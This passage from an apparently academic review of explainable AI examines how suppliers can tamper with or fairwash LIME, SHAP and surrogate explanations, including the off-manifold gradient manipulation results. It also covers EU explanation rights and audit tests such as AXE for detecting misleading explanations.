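
Retraining still requires choosing a neighbourhood. A fidelity penalty measured over a wide neighbourhood would push training to flatten the ripple, but one measured over a very narrow neighbourhood would leave it in place, because a line already fits the ripple model closely there. So before training begins, the owner must know how far from the explained point readers will apply each explanation.

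### Honest error only

None of these methods protects a reader from a supplier who wants to mislead. Most query the model with synthetic inputs and rely on it treating them like real ones. Slack and colleagues expect BayesLIME to be vulnerable to known attacks on LIME if it uses the same perturbations, and a narrow interval could then make a false explanation more convincing. MASALA fits its surrogates to real records, but someone has to supply those records, and the model's owner has full control over training for explainability.

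A dishonest supplier can exploit adjustable settings, since the kernel width alone can determine whether a feature appears to count for or against an applicant. A published range is harder to abuse because an auditor can test it with fresh queries, provided that the model produces the same outputs for the auditor as it would for customers.

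## Tampered explanations: what they are and who can produce them

Tampering requires both a deliberate change and a misleading result. It isn't tampering if a one-point explanation misleads unintentionally, or if a bank tries to hide a bias but the bias still appears in its letter.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, call an explanation misleading if a person who sees it reaches the wrong verdict on whether to trust the model. They determine the right verdict by showing other people the model itself. By this test, the bank's letter misleads applicants who accept the refusal after reading the three reasons but would have contested it if they had seen how the model works.

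### What a supplier can change

Several organisations may help produce the explanation an applicant receives. A bank might buy its model from one company, run explanation software from another and have its own staff write the letter. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou go through the stages of this process in order and find that manipulation is possible at each one.

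| What changes | Who has access | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| The model or its training data | The developer or owner of the model | Harmless-looking reasons for biased decisions |
| The input | Whoever submits or stores the case | Different reasons for the same decision |
| The explanation method, its settings or its reference data | Whoever runs the explanation software | Reasons that depend on the supplier's choices |
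| The choice among finished explanations | Whoever sends the letter | A technically correct explanation that suits the supplier |

Goethals and colleagues concentrate on the last two rows, because a supplier of explanations often has no authority over the model. The altered photographs described earlier are examples of changed inputs. Such a change would probably be easier to notice in tabular data.

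The obvious motive for tampering is to avoid liability for a biased or faulty model, but Goethals and colleagues also describe suppliers who want to earn money or promote their own beliefs. A clinic could pick the explanation that points to the most expensive treatment. An employer could suggest achievable changes to the applicants it likes and tell the others that they would have needed to be younger. The employer's model may still be fair, since the unequal treatment is in the explanations. Some suppliers might mean well, for instance by avoiding explanations that reinforce stereotypes, but this is still tampering if it misleads the reader.

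### Hard cases

Suppose a firm runs LIME ten times for a refused applicant and sends only the list that makes the firm look best. All ten lists are genuine LIME outputs. If the applicant's postcode, which reveals a good deal about ethnicity in this city, appears in 80% of runs, the chance that it appears in all ten is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. The firm therefore has about an 89% chance of getting at least one list without the postcode. The applicant will assume that list is typical.

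This is tampering because the firm ran the software ten times, kept the best list, and left this out of the letter. Anyone who can rerun the software could do the same, and staff who handle complaints have a motive. If the firm had reported in the letter that the postcode appeared in eight of the ten runs, the same explanations would not have misled anyone.

A developer who tunes the kernel width until a sensitive feature disappears from the explanation is a harder case, because an honest analyst might have chosen the same width. In the example from Garreau and von Luxburg, changing the width from 1 to 0.53 removed one of two equally important features. Unlike the honest analyst, the developer would have kept searching if the feature had still been on the list. The developer controls the settings and may want to get the model through an internal review. But the result is tampering only if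 the feature matters in the region where the reader will apply the explanation. If the model ignores the feature there, and the wider kernel picked it up from distant cases, the explanation is accurate even though the developer chose the width to hide the feature.

A default setting can hide a bias just as well. LIME's default width depends only on the number of columns, and its developers had no particular bank in mind when they set it, so they had access but no motive to hide a bank's bias. A bank that uses the default has a motive, but it isn't choosing to hide anything if it doesn't know about the effect. The explanation is misleading, but it only counts as tampering once someone at the bank notices the effect and keeps the default because of it. Goethals and colleagues likewise exclude suppliers who serve the reader badly out of ignorance and include those who do so knowingly. A bank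 that deliberately avoids checking falls somewhere in between, which is a good reason for regulators to require the check.

The letter could be identical in all three cases, so an auditor who sees only letters may be unable to tell tampering from accident.

### Fairwashing

Most research on the motives for tampering concerns fairwashing, which means creating a false impression that a model is ethical. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues introduced the term in *Fairwashing* (2019). They imagine a company that fears an audit of its model and shows the auditor a simple surrogate that looks fairer.

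To test whether such surrogates exist, they trained two random forests, one to predict high incomes from US census data and one to predict which offenders in Florida would reoffend within two years. They measured unfairness as the gap between two groups in the rate of positive predictions. Then they searched for short lists of if-then rules that matched each forest's predictions as often as possible but had less than half its gap.

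| Prediction | Groups | Gap in the model | Gap in the surrogate | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Men and women | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending | Black and white offenders | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

Fidelity here is the share of people for whom the surrogate and the model give the same prediction. An automated auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important feature in the income model but the least important in its surrogate. The surrogate for reoffending is less faithful, since it disagrees with the model in one case out of four.

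These surrogates describe the whole model, but the researchers also produced local explanations for 2,634 women whom the income model had turned down. At the strongest setting, they found a rule list for each woman that gave the model's answer for her and showed no gap between men and women among the cases around her. However, they counted a local explanation as faithful if it matched the model at the explained input alone. A rule that turns everyone down would pass, because it agrees with each refusal and treats men and women alike. We can therefore conclude little from the local result about explanations that must also hold for similar people.

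The evidence on whole-model surrogates is much stronger. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) covered four datasets, four kinds of black-box model and four measures of fairness. Logistic regressions less than half as unfair as the black-box model had a fidelity above 92% on census data, 96% on bank marketing data, 90% on credit-card default data and 81% on reoffending data. The credit-card result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the black-box models' unfairness on that dataset was only about 0.03.

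Simple arithmetic explains how high fidelity and a smaller gap can go together. Suppose a bank's model approves 300 of 500 men and 220 of 500 women, a gap of 16 percentage points. A surrogate that approves 40 more of the women and otherwise copies the model has a fidelity of 96%, but its gap is only 8 points. Fidelity counts every disagreement equally, while the gap depends on which group the disagreements fall in. If the smaller group makes up a share $q$ of the population, a surrogate with fidelity $F$ can understate the gap by as much as

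$$\frac{1-F}{q}$$

If a minority makes up 10% of cases, a surrogate with 98% fidelity could hide a gap of up to 20 points. That maximum requires all of the surrogate's errors to fall within the minority, which may not be possible with a simple surrogate.

An explanation can thus have high fidelity and still look much fairer than the model. The surrogates that Aïvodji and colleagues built for one set of people had similar fidelity and fairness when tested on other people. Many also closely matched other models. One surrogate for a neural network trained on the census data had a fidelity of 95% to that network and between 93% and 95% to three other kinds of model. A company could therefore update its model and keep using the same misleading explanation.

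To measure the risk better, they propose computing the range of unfairness among all surrogates that reach a given fidelity. If the range is wide, a surrogate's apparent fairness is weak evidence about the model. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) go further and call fairwashing a structural risk of every explanation computed after the decision. The experiments support this more directly for surrogates of whole models than for explanations of single decisions.

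### A study of trust in bail decisions

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether misleading explanations change what people with relevant knowledge think of a model. They recruited 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with how judges decide on bail, and showed them the 37 features in a dataset of about 32,000 released defendants. The students most often rejected race and gender as grounds for a prediction. They most often chose earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court as relevant features.

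The researchers then built a model that the students should distrust. It used race and gender, ignored the two favoured features and was 83% accurate. They also built three explanations of the model, each a high-fidelity set of if-then rules. Each of 41 students saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
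|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The students' trust depended almost entirely on whether race and gender appeared in the explanations, and they gave the same reason in their written answers. This happened even though they were warned that the explanations showed only correlations.

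Each percentage comes from only about ten students. If 9.1% and 88% stand for one student in eleven and eight in nine, chance alone would produce such a large difference less than once in a thousand experiments, but the difference between 70% and 88% could be due to one or two students. The study also gave students explanations of a whole model and asked them a yes/no question with nothing at stake, so it does not show how often a letter would mislead refused applicants.

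The remaining six students could ask the explanation software questions, such as how the model treats defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. The group is far too small to prove that interaction helps, but the result fits the idea that people notice a problem when they can choose what to ask.

Lakkaraju and Bastani also give an example in which a surrogate with perfect fidelity is still misleading. Suppose two features have the same value in every real case, and people accept decisions based on one but object to decisions based on the other. If the model uses only the objectionable feature and the surrogate uses only the acceptable one, the surrogate will match every decision the model makes but give the wrong reason for it.

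### When supplier and reader are opponents

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that the trouble goes beyond individual cheats. "Post-hoc" explanations are those computed after the decision, such as LIME's and SHAP's. A context is adversarial if the supplier and the recipient have opposed interests, as a bank and a refused applicant do. The argument runs as follows:

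1. The law wants explanations to build trust and to help people contest a decision or do better next time. Only a correct explanation can do this.
2. In an adversarial context, the supplier has no incentive to give real insight into the model and every incentive to make the decision hard to contest.
3. A complicated black-box model has no single true reason for a decision, so there is no correct explanation to compare the supplier's with.
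4. The supplier chooses the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the exact shape of the model. Each of these choices can change the explanation.
5. The supplier can therefore pick a convenient explanation that nobody can prove wrong.
6. An examiner who is allowed to query the model can test its decisions directly and does not need the explanations.

"Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts" concludes that local post-hoc explanations in such contexts are "either trivial or harmful". It does not extend this objection to settings where everyone shares the same goal, such as debugging or scientific research.

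The fourth premise has good experimental support, from examples that don't require an attack on the software. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each model. A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have reversed the decision, and every applicant in the German credit data had more than 100 of them. In an artificial example, limiting SHAP's reference data to the person's own group moved nearly all the attribution from one feature to another.

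The third premise is true of complicated models but too weak for the argument, because some explanations can be less defensible than others even when no single one is correct. The tangent in the debt example predicted a score of −0.75 for an applicant who cut debts to 40%, which is wrong however many other explanations exist. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner can rule out unreasonable methods, and that researchers have found principled ways to set LIME's kernel width.

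Methods also disagree partly because they answer different questions, as a SHAP share and a slope do. Bordt and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the supplier's freedom to choose the question is the problem. This reply is convincing as long as nobody else sets the question. Goethals and colleagues want governments to set it, by agreeing on a method for each kind of use after hearing the people affected. Independent auditors would check compliance, and until this system is in place, suppliers would have to disclose their method and settings. These measures would remove much, but not all, of the freedom in the fourth premise. A bank could still pick whichever of several equally accurate models had the most presentable explanations, and an examiner would struggle to show that the choice was improper.

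The two sides' interests may also be less opposed than they appear. Bordt and colleagues note that a supplier who gives a false explanation loses trust in a long relationship but not in a single exchange. A bank may deal with an applicant only once, but it deals with its regulator for years, so it has a reason to be honest if the regulator has some way to catch false explanations.

The sixth premise applies to examiners but not to applicants, who can't query the model. An applicant who has never missed a payment but reads "two or more missed payments" learns that the bank's records are wrong, and can contest the refusal without knowing the model's true reasons. But a bank that tampers with its explanations could leave that reason out. Even for examiners, Bordt and colleagues say more research is needed to establish what queries can reveal.

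The argument is strongest against explanations offered as proof of fairness, because a bank that selects its own explanations gives poor evidence that it does not discriminate. It is less convincing as an argument against telling refused applicants why they were refused. Where society is unwilling to give the supplier of an explanation any discretion, Bordt and colleagues recommend models simple enough to read directly. They expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this where the parties have opposing interests.

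### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act was still a draft when Bordt and colleagues wrote, and they read it as creating no general duty to explain. Article 86 of the final Act contains a right to an explanation. A person can ask the organisation that used the AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The current wording appears in the law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

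The right covers decisions based on the output of high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law grants the same right.

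It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify and govern the high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027. Article 86 was not postponed, so it appears to apply already. But it depends on the concept of a high-risk system, and it is uncertain whether anyone can rely on it before the classification rules take effect. Systems already in use on 2 December 2027 generally fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so a bank could keep an old scoring model outside Article 86 for years.

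The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives applicants an older right. As Bordt and colleagues describe it, organisations that make automated decisions must supply "meaningful information about the logic involved". If a decision is fully automated and has significant effects, the person can also demand human intervention and contest the result. The regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble, which is not binding, and lawyers long disagreed about whether people had a right to one. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about an automated credit check in Austria that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

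An explanation that hides what drove a decision would hardly meet that standard. But neither law prescribes an explanation method, a neighbourhood or a minimum fidelity, so the bank still makes most of the choices that determine which reasons appear in its letter.

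## Why a model's decisions do not fix its explanation

Even a complete record of a bank's decisions does not determine the explanation of its model. Two models can give every real applicant the same score and still have completely different gradients, LIME coefficients and SHAP shares. These methods depend on how a model responds to changes that could not occur in a real record, and the two models can respond differently to those changes.

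### The thin set where real records lie

The features in a record depend on one another; tax, for example, rises with income. If $D$ features reflect only $d$ underlying quantities, real records lie on a $d$-dimensional set inside the $D$-dimensional space of all possible inputs, much as a sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional room. This set is called the data manifold.

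SHAP evaluates the model off the data manifold when it fills in missing features with values from other people. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) points out that in census data this can combine "never married" with "husband". Computing a gradient doesn't require impossible records, but the gradient still includes the model's slope in directions that lead off the manifold.

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how much of a network's gradient points along the manifold that its data lie on. They generated 1,024-pixel images of handwritten digits that lie exactly on a 10-dimensional manifold. At each image, the directions in which a small change stays close to the manifold form the tangent space. For an ordinary network that nobody had tampered with, the part of the gradient in the tangent space had on average 0.31 of the gradient's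 length, compared with about 0.1 for a random direction. About 90% of the gradient's squared length was therefore in directions that lead off the manifold.

### What the data leave open

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved how much freedom this gives to anyone who wants a particular explanation. Suppose the data lie on a smooth $d$-dimensional manifold, and $g$ is a classifier whose slopes are bounded. Pick any target explanation $h$. Then there is another classifier $\tilde g$ that equals $g$ everywhere on the manifold and whose gradient satisfies

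$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\bigl(\nabla_i \tilde g(x) - h_i(x)\bigr)^2 \le \frac{d}{D}$$

at every point $x$ of the manifold. Both explanations are on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5, which leaves the relative importance of the features unchanged.

The proof uses coordinates in which the first $d$ run along the manifold and the others cross it, so that the crossing coordinates are zero on the manifold. It then defines

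$$\tilde g(x) = g(x_1,\dots,x_d) + \sum_{i=d+1}^{D} h_i(x_1,\dots,x_d)\,x_i$$

Every added term is zero on the manifold, so the outputs there stay the same, but the slope in each crossing direction now equals the target. The slopes along the manifold cannot change, because the outputs for real cases fix them. Each of these $d$ slopes adds at most 1 to the sum, which gives the bound. On a curved manifold, the proof builds such a function for each small patch and blends these functions.

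For the digit images, the bound is 10/1,024, or just under 0.01. This bound is less impressive when the target highlights only a few pixels, because a blank map would also be within 0.01 of a target with 4% of its pixels at the maximum value and the rest at zero.

The theorem shows that a suitable function exists, but a network of a given design may be unable to learn it. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) note in *How to track your tangent space* that a trained network's capacity and training constrain its behaviour off the manifold. Anders and colleagues came close to the theorem's result in experiments. They altered image classifiers so that the explanation of any picture resembled the number 42, with a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. Accuracy fell by at most 0.24 percentage points on images of digits and clothing, and by 0.4 to 0.9 points on the more varied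 photographs of CIFAR-10.

### One set of loan decisions, two sets of weights

In a loan example from the same paper, a logistic regression adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability of approval. Gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, income runs from 0 to 1, and everyone pays 40% of their income in tax. The model's weights are 0.9 on gender, 0.1 on income and 0 on tax, so it discriminates heavily against women.

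Since tax equals 0.4 times income, the quantity (0.4 × income − tax) is zero for every applicant. Adding 1,000 times this quantity changes nobody's total:

$$0.9\,\text{gender} + 0.1\,\text{income} + 1000\,(0.4\,\text{income} - \text{tax}) = 0.9\,\text{gender} + 400.1\,\text{income} - 1000\,\text{tax}$$

A woman with an income of 0.7 pays 0.28 in tax. Her total is −0.83 with either set of weights, and her probability of approval is 0.30. A man with the same income has a probability of 0.73.

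Anders and colleagues compute the gradient before the score is converted into a probability, so the explanation is the list of weights. Gender accounts for 90% of the total absolute weight in the first list and less than 0.1% in the second. With $d = 2$ and $D = 3$, the theorem's bound is 0.67, which is too loose to be useful. The trick still works because the bank can make the multiplier arbitrarily large, so one free direction is enough to make gender's share negligible.

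The two models agree only if tax is exactly 40% of income. If the woman's recorded tax were too low by 0.001, the second model would raise her probability from 0.30 to 0.54. A smaller multiplier would make the model less sensitive to such errors but leave gender more visible in the explanation. Anders and colleagues call the example oversimplified.

### Projecting onto changes that real records can make

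They propose to remove the part of the gradient that points off the manifold and keep only its projection onto the tangent space. In the loan example, the direction $n = (0, 0.4, -1)$ is perpendicular to the plane on which all records satisfy the tax rule. For the first list of weights, the projection is

$$w - \frac{w \cdot n}{n \cdot n}\,n = (0.9,\ 0.1,\ 0) - \frac{0.04}{1.16}\,(0,\ 0.4,\ -1) \approx (0.9,\ 0.086,\ 0.034)$$

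The second list differs from the first by a multiple of $n$, so it has the same projection, and gender again has the largest weight. Tax now has a weight of 0.034, although the first model ignores it. Each extra unit of income brings 0.4 units of tax, so the combined effect is 0.086 + 0.4 × 0.034, which equals the original 0.1 up to rounding.

The same holds for any two models that agree on the manifold, provided the analyst knows the manifold exactly. Usually the analyst has to estimate it. For images of digits and clothing, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat surface through each image's nearest neighbours in the training data. This failed for CIFAR-10, where the nearest neighbours were different pictures rather than slight variations of the same one. For that dataset, they trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and rebuild it, and used the directions in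 which the rebuilt images could vary. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. Anders and colleagues describe the task as computationally demanding and challenging for larger images, such as those in ImageNet.

A small error in the estimate can greatly distort the result. If the analyst takes the tax rate to be 41% instead of 40%, the second list projects to about (0.9, −8.5, −3.5), and gender makes up only 7% of it.

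Categorical features cause a different problem. Gender takes only two values here, so the real records lie on two parallel lines within the plane. A woman's nearest neighbours are all women, and a line fitted through them keeps gender constant. Projecting onto that line gives about (0, 0.086, 0.034) for both models, so gender disappears even from the explanation of the untampered model. The loan example avoids this because the tax rule determines the whole plane, but an analyst who estimated the tangent space from data with many categorical features could hide the discrimination the projection is meant to reveal.

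A developer who expects the projection can also try to manipulate the projected explanation. Anders and colleagues tested this on images and found that projected explanations were considerably more robust than ordinary ones, though not immune to manipulation.

Projection can also discard useful information. Mackey and colleagues applied it to a method that interprets a language model's internal states using the average slopes between its layers. The projected versions performed much worse because the off-manifold slopes carried much of the signal. This was partly because slopes along the manifold tended to cancel when averaged over many inputs, which does not happen when explaining a single loan decision.

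### False, or true of the wrong inputs

LIME and SHAP explanations also depend on how the model behaves on inputs unlike real cases. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) found that when models decided by a protected trait alone, both methods mostly ranked another feature first.

Such explanations are not obviously false, because the weights of 400.1 and −1,000 describe the second loan model correctly. The model would give a much lower score to a record with more tax for the same income. The weights mislead only when someone takes them as the reasons for decisions about real people.

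Researchers have argued over this mostly in connection with SHAP, where the dispute concerns how to fill in missing features. The marginal rule, which Kernel SHAP uses in practice, draws them from the whole population. The conditional rule draws them only from people who share the known features:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

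Here $S$ is the set of known features and $\bar S$ the set of missing ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026) state in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the two rules agree only if the features are independent.

For the woman with an income of 0.7, suppose that average income is 0.5 and that there are equal numbers of men and women with the same spread of incomes. Her total is then 0.88 below average, and the rules divide this difference as follows:

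| Rule | Loan model | Gender | Income | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | First | −0.90 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Marginal | Second | −0.90 | 80.02 | −80.00 |
| Conditional | Either | −0.90 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

### The case for all inputs

The conditional rule gives tax half the credit for the financial features, although the first model never uses tax. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider this a conceptual mistake. In their example, the model returns $x_1$, and a second feature $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average, and the conditional rule credits 0.25 to each feature. The marginal rule credits 0.5 to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$.

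They argue that a model is a technical system whose inputs cause its output, however the features are related in the outside world, so to find the effect of one input, we should change it and leave the others alone. Their numerical tests favour the marginal rule, but these tests are close to circular. They use linear models and treat the shares from the linear formula given earlier as correct, and the marginal rule gives exactly those shares.

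*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) reports a more practical test on data from a lending website. The researchers ranked each applicant's features by each rule, then set the top features to their population averages one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This suggests that the marginal rule is better for people who want to change their score, but only if they can change one feature without changing the others. An applicant who followed the marginal shares for the second loan model would have to pay less tax on the same income, which they cannot do.

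A stronger argument for looking beyond today's records is that unrealistic inputs can become real. If the government cut the tax rate from 40% to 35%, the woman's total under the second model would rise from −0.83 to about 34, and approval would be practically certain. Under the first model, nothing would change. Only the marginal explanation reveals this difference, because the conditional explanation is identical for both models.

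### The case for real cases

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that many different formulas produce the same outputs on real records. If the other features determine a person's sex, a bank can replace sex in its formula with an expression built from those features. The new formula doesn't use sex directly but gives the same output for every real person. The marginal rule then gives sex a share of zero, while the conditional rule gives it the same share as in the old formula.

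A similar experiment used census data. One neural network predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and a second version was trained to depend less on sex. The two made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. Averaged over the data, the marginal share for sex was zero in the second version, while the conditional shares were similar in both. The remaining 1.5% of predictions could still matter for fairness if most of them concerned women.

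Their other argument is that nobody has trained or tested the model on unrealistic inputs, so its outputs there may be meaningless. They built artificial records with 20 features, normally all close to 0 or all close to 1. In the outliers, the first five features took the opposite value from the rest. A detector identified every outlier, and a good explanation should have given those five features the largest shares. The marginal rule failed to do this for a quarter of outliers when there was very little noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional rule failed far less often.

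The marginal rule went wrong because mixing values from different records creates new outliers, and the detector responds to them. The rule's shares may correctly describe how the detector treats such mixtures, but someone investigating a flagged record wants to know what is unusual about that record.

The conditional rule also has weaknesses. Frye and colleagues show that when a model predicts as well as the data allow, conditional shares measure how informative each feature is about the outcome. They then give little information about the particular model. The rule also requires estimates of how the features depend on one another for up to $2^D$ sets of known features.

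A supplier can also manipulate conditional shares by adding a column. Suppose a prediction rises by 1 only when features A and B are both known. Each gets a share of 1/2. If the table also contains an exact copy of B, A gets 2/3, and B and its copy get 1/6 each. The copy cuts B's listed share by two-thirds without changing any decision, so a supplier could use it to make a protected trait look less important. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe this effect of redundant features and call the choice between the two rules a "catch-22".

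### Attempts at a compromise

Two researchers who had defended the marginal rule later helped modify it. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, still change each input separately but discard combinations outside a region of realistic records. They argue that behaviour on the data manifold mainly characterises a model.

This helps when features are loosely related. When one feature is an exact copy of another, only combinations in which the two match are realistic, so the unused copy again gets 0.25. The method also needs a classifier to recognise realistic records, and *RelShap* (2026) notes that the explanations may depend on the classifier's quality.

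Others use knowledge of cause and effect. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) rejects the separation between a model's inputs and the features of real people. If income determines tax, raising income in the calculation should raise tax too. But changing tax does not change income, so this method still queries the second loan model with impossible records. *Asymmetric Shapley values* avoids such records by introducing causes before their effects. For both loan models, it credits 0.02 to income and nothing to tax. However, someone must decide which features are causes, and Kumar and colleagues consider the method's sensitivity to such prior knowledge a significant limitation.

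### Choosing by the question

Chen and colleagues conclude that the right rule depends on the application, and recommend the marginal rule for loan applicants and the conditional rule for scientists who use a model to study the world. In a test with 1,000 genes, 40 of which determined a simulated drug response, the conditional ranking recovered more of those 40 than the marginal ranking did.

The inputs an explanation should cover depend on its purpose, though. An engineer who wants to know how a model would handle a tax reform or a typing error needs an explanation that covers unrealistic inputs, while a regulator investigating discrimination needs one that covers real applicants. The two loan models turn down exactly the same women, so an explanation that makes only one of them look discriminatory is poor evidence about how the bank treats women.

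Readers' preferences do not settle which explanation to use. Analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) gave the highest clarity ratings to a variant of SHAP that treats all missing features as independent, even though this makes impossible combinations of feature values more common. By contrast, participants in the image study by Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues found the part of an explanation in the tangent space easier to make sense of than the part outside it, in all 580 comparisons.

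Sarpong and Commey write that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and want anyone who publishes an explanation to state its assumptions. A bank that named its rule would at least tell readers which inputs its reasons describe. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) points out that without access to the model, an explanation can only be true to the data, so people who have only records and decisions have no choice.

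## Testing explanations for tampering with queries and real records

An auditor who has real records and the model's decisions on them can use both to check someone else's explanations. A supplier can alter how a model treats impossible inputs without changing any of these decisions, so the decisions are better evidence than the explanation. Projection onto the tangent space also uses real records, but it requires the model's gradient and an estimate of the data manifold. Researchers have proposed several tests that need neither. The value of these tests depends on whether they can distinguish tampering from an honest explanation that holds at only one point, and whether they still work when the supplier knows about them.

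### Predicting decisions from the advertised features

If a refusal letter gives debts as the main reason, applicants with similar debts should mostly have received the same decision. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a score called AXE, calculated from real records, the model's decision on each and an explanation for each.

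1. From each explanation, take the $n$ features with the largest weights, ignoring their signs.
2. Find the $k$ records closest to the explained one, measuring distance on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's decision on the explained record from its decisions on those neighbours.
4. Report the share of records for which the prediction is right.

The target is the model's decision, not the true outcome, so the score describes the model even if its decisions are bad. Computing the score requires no synthetic inputs.

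Suppose a bank's model approves every man and refuses every woman, while the bank's letters give debts as the main reason. An auditor obtains ten records and sets $n$ and $k$ to 1.

| Debts (% of income) | Gender | Decision | Decision on the nearest other applicant by debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Man | Approved | Refused |
| 22 | Woman | Refused | Approved |
| 27 | Woman | Refused | Refused |
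| 31 | Woman | Refused | Refused |
| 38 | Man | Approved | Approved |
| 41 | Man | Approved | Approved |
| 46 | Man | Approved | Approved |
| 52 | Woman | Refused | Approved |
| 55 | Man | Approved | Refused |
| 62 | Woman | Refused | Approved |

Predicting the decisions from debts gets five of the ten right, no better than tossing a coin. Predicting them from gender gets all ten right, because everyone of the same gender received the same decision. There are 252 ways to distribute five approvals among ten people, and only one gives them to all five men, so this is unlikely to be luck.

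The auditor here leaves each applicant out of their own comparison, a step the published algorithm does not include. Without it, each applicant in the table would be their own nearest neighbour, and debts would also score ten out of ten.

### Reported results for AXE

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models like those of Slack and colleagues, which base their decisions on a protected feature but lead LIME or SHAP to rank a harmless one first. They used the German Credit, COMPAS, and Communities and Crime datasets; the last covers violent crime in US communities. For each model, they wrote explanations by hand that each named a single feature, and compared the explanations' average scores.

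| Dataset | Protected feature | Advertised features | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.99–1.00 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.62 |
| COMPAS | 0.96–0.99 | 0.73–0.76 | 0.53 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.96–1.00 | 0.76–0.77 | 0.78–0.79 |

The protected feature scored highest for all ten models. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026), a shorter paper on models that make similar predictions in different ways, reports this as a 100% detection rate. The result is narrower than it sounds because the models used only the protected feature on real records, which is the easiest case, and the test compared an explanation that named this feature with others that did not. An auditor who did not think to test the protected feature would see only a score of about 0.7 for the advertised one.

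A score of 0.7 is hard to judge on its own. An uninformative explanation scores near 0.5, as Rawal and colleagues expect, only when approvals and refusals are about equally common. If a model approves 80% of applicants, a useless feature can score about 0.8, because most neighbours of any record were approved. The auditor should therefore compare each score with the score from always predicting the most common decision.

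### Why perturbation scores did worse

Two older scores measure how much the model's output changes when some of its inputs are perturbed. The first perturbs the features that the explanation ranks highest, and a large change counts in the explanation's favor. The second perturbs the lowest-ranked features, so a small change is better. In the same ten comparisons, the first score failed three times and the second failed seven times. For a German Credit model built to mislead LIME, the first score was 0.148 for the advertised feature and only 0.032 for gender.

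These scores measure an explanation's quality by how well it agrees with the model on synthetic inputs. Rawal and colleagues point out that the best-scoring explanation will then be the one fitted to minimise that same error. With squared error and normally distributed noise, that explanation is a form of LIME. A model that behaves differently on synthetic inputs than on real ones can therefore make both the explanation and its score misleading.

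Perturbation tests can fail even when nobody has tampered with the model. Rawal and colleagues generated 20,000 points in four clusters and tested a model that used only the first of two features. Around the centre of one cluster, small perturbations never crossed the decision boundary, so the first perturbation score was zero for both features. Larger perturbations crossed it but were more likely to land where there were no real data. AXE gave the first feature a score of about 1.0 and the second about 0.5 across a wide range of $k$.

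### Features that stand in for one another

AXE measures how well a feature predicts a model's decisions, so a feature the model doesn't use can still score well. Suppose that every woman in the table except the one with debts of 62% works part-time, and that all the men work full-time. If the auditor predicts each applicant's decision from the majority decision among the others with the same working hours, nine of the ten predictions will be right, even though the model doesn't use working hours.

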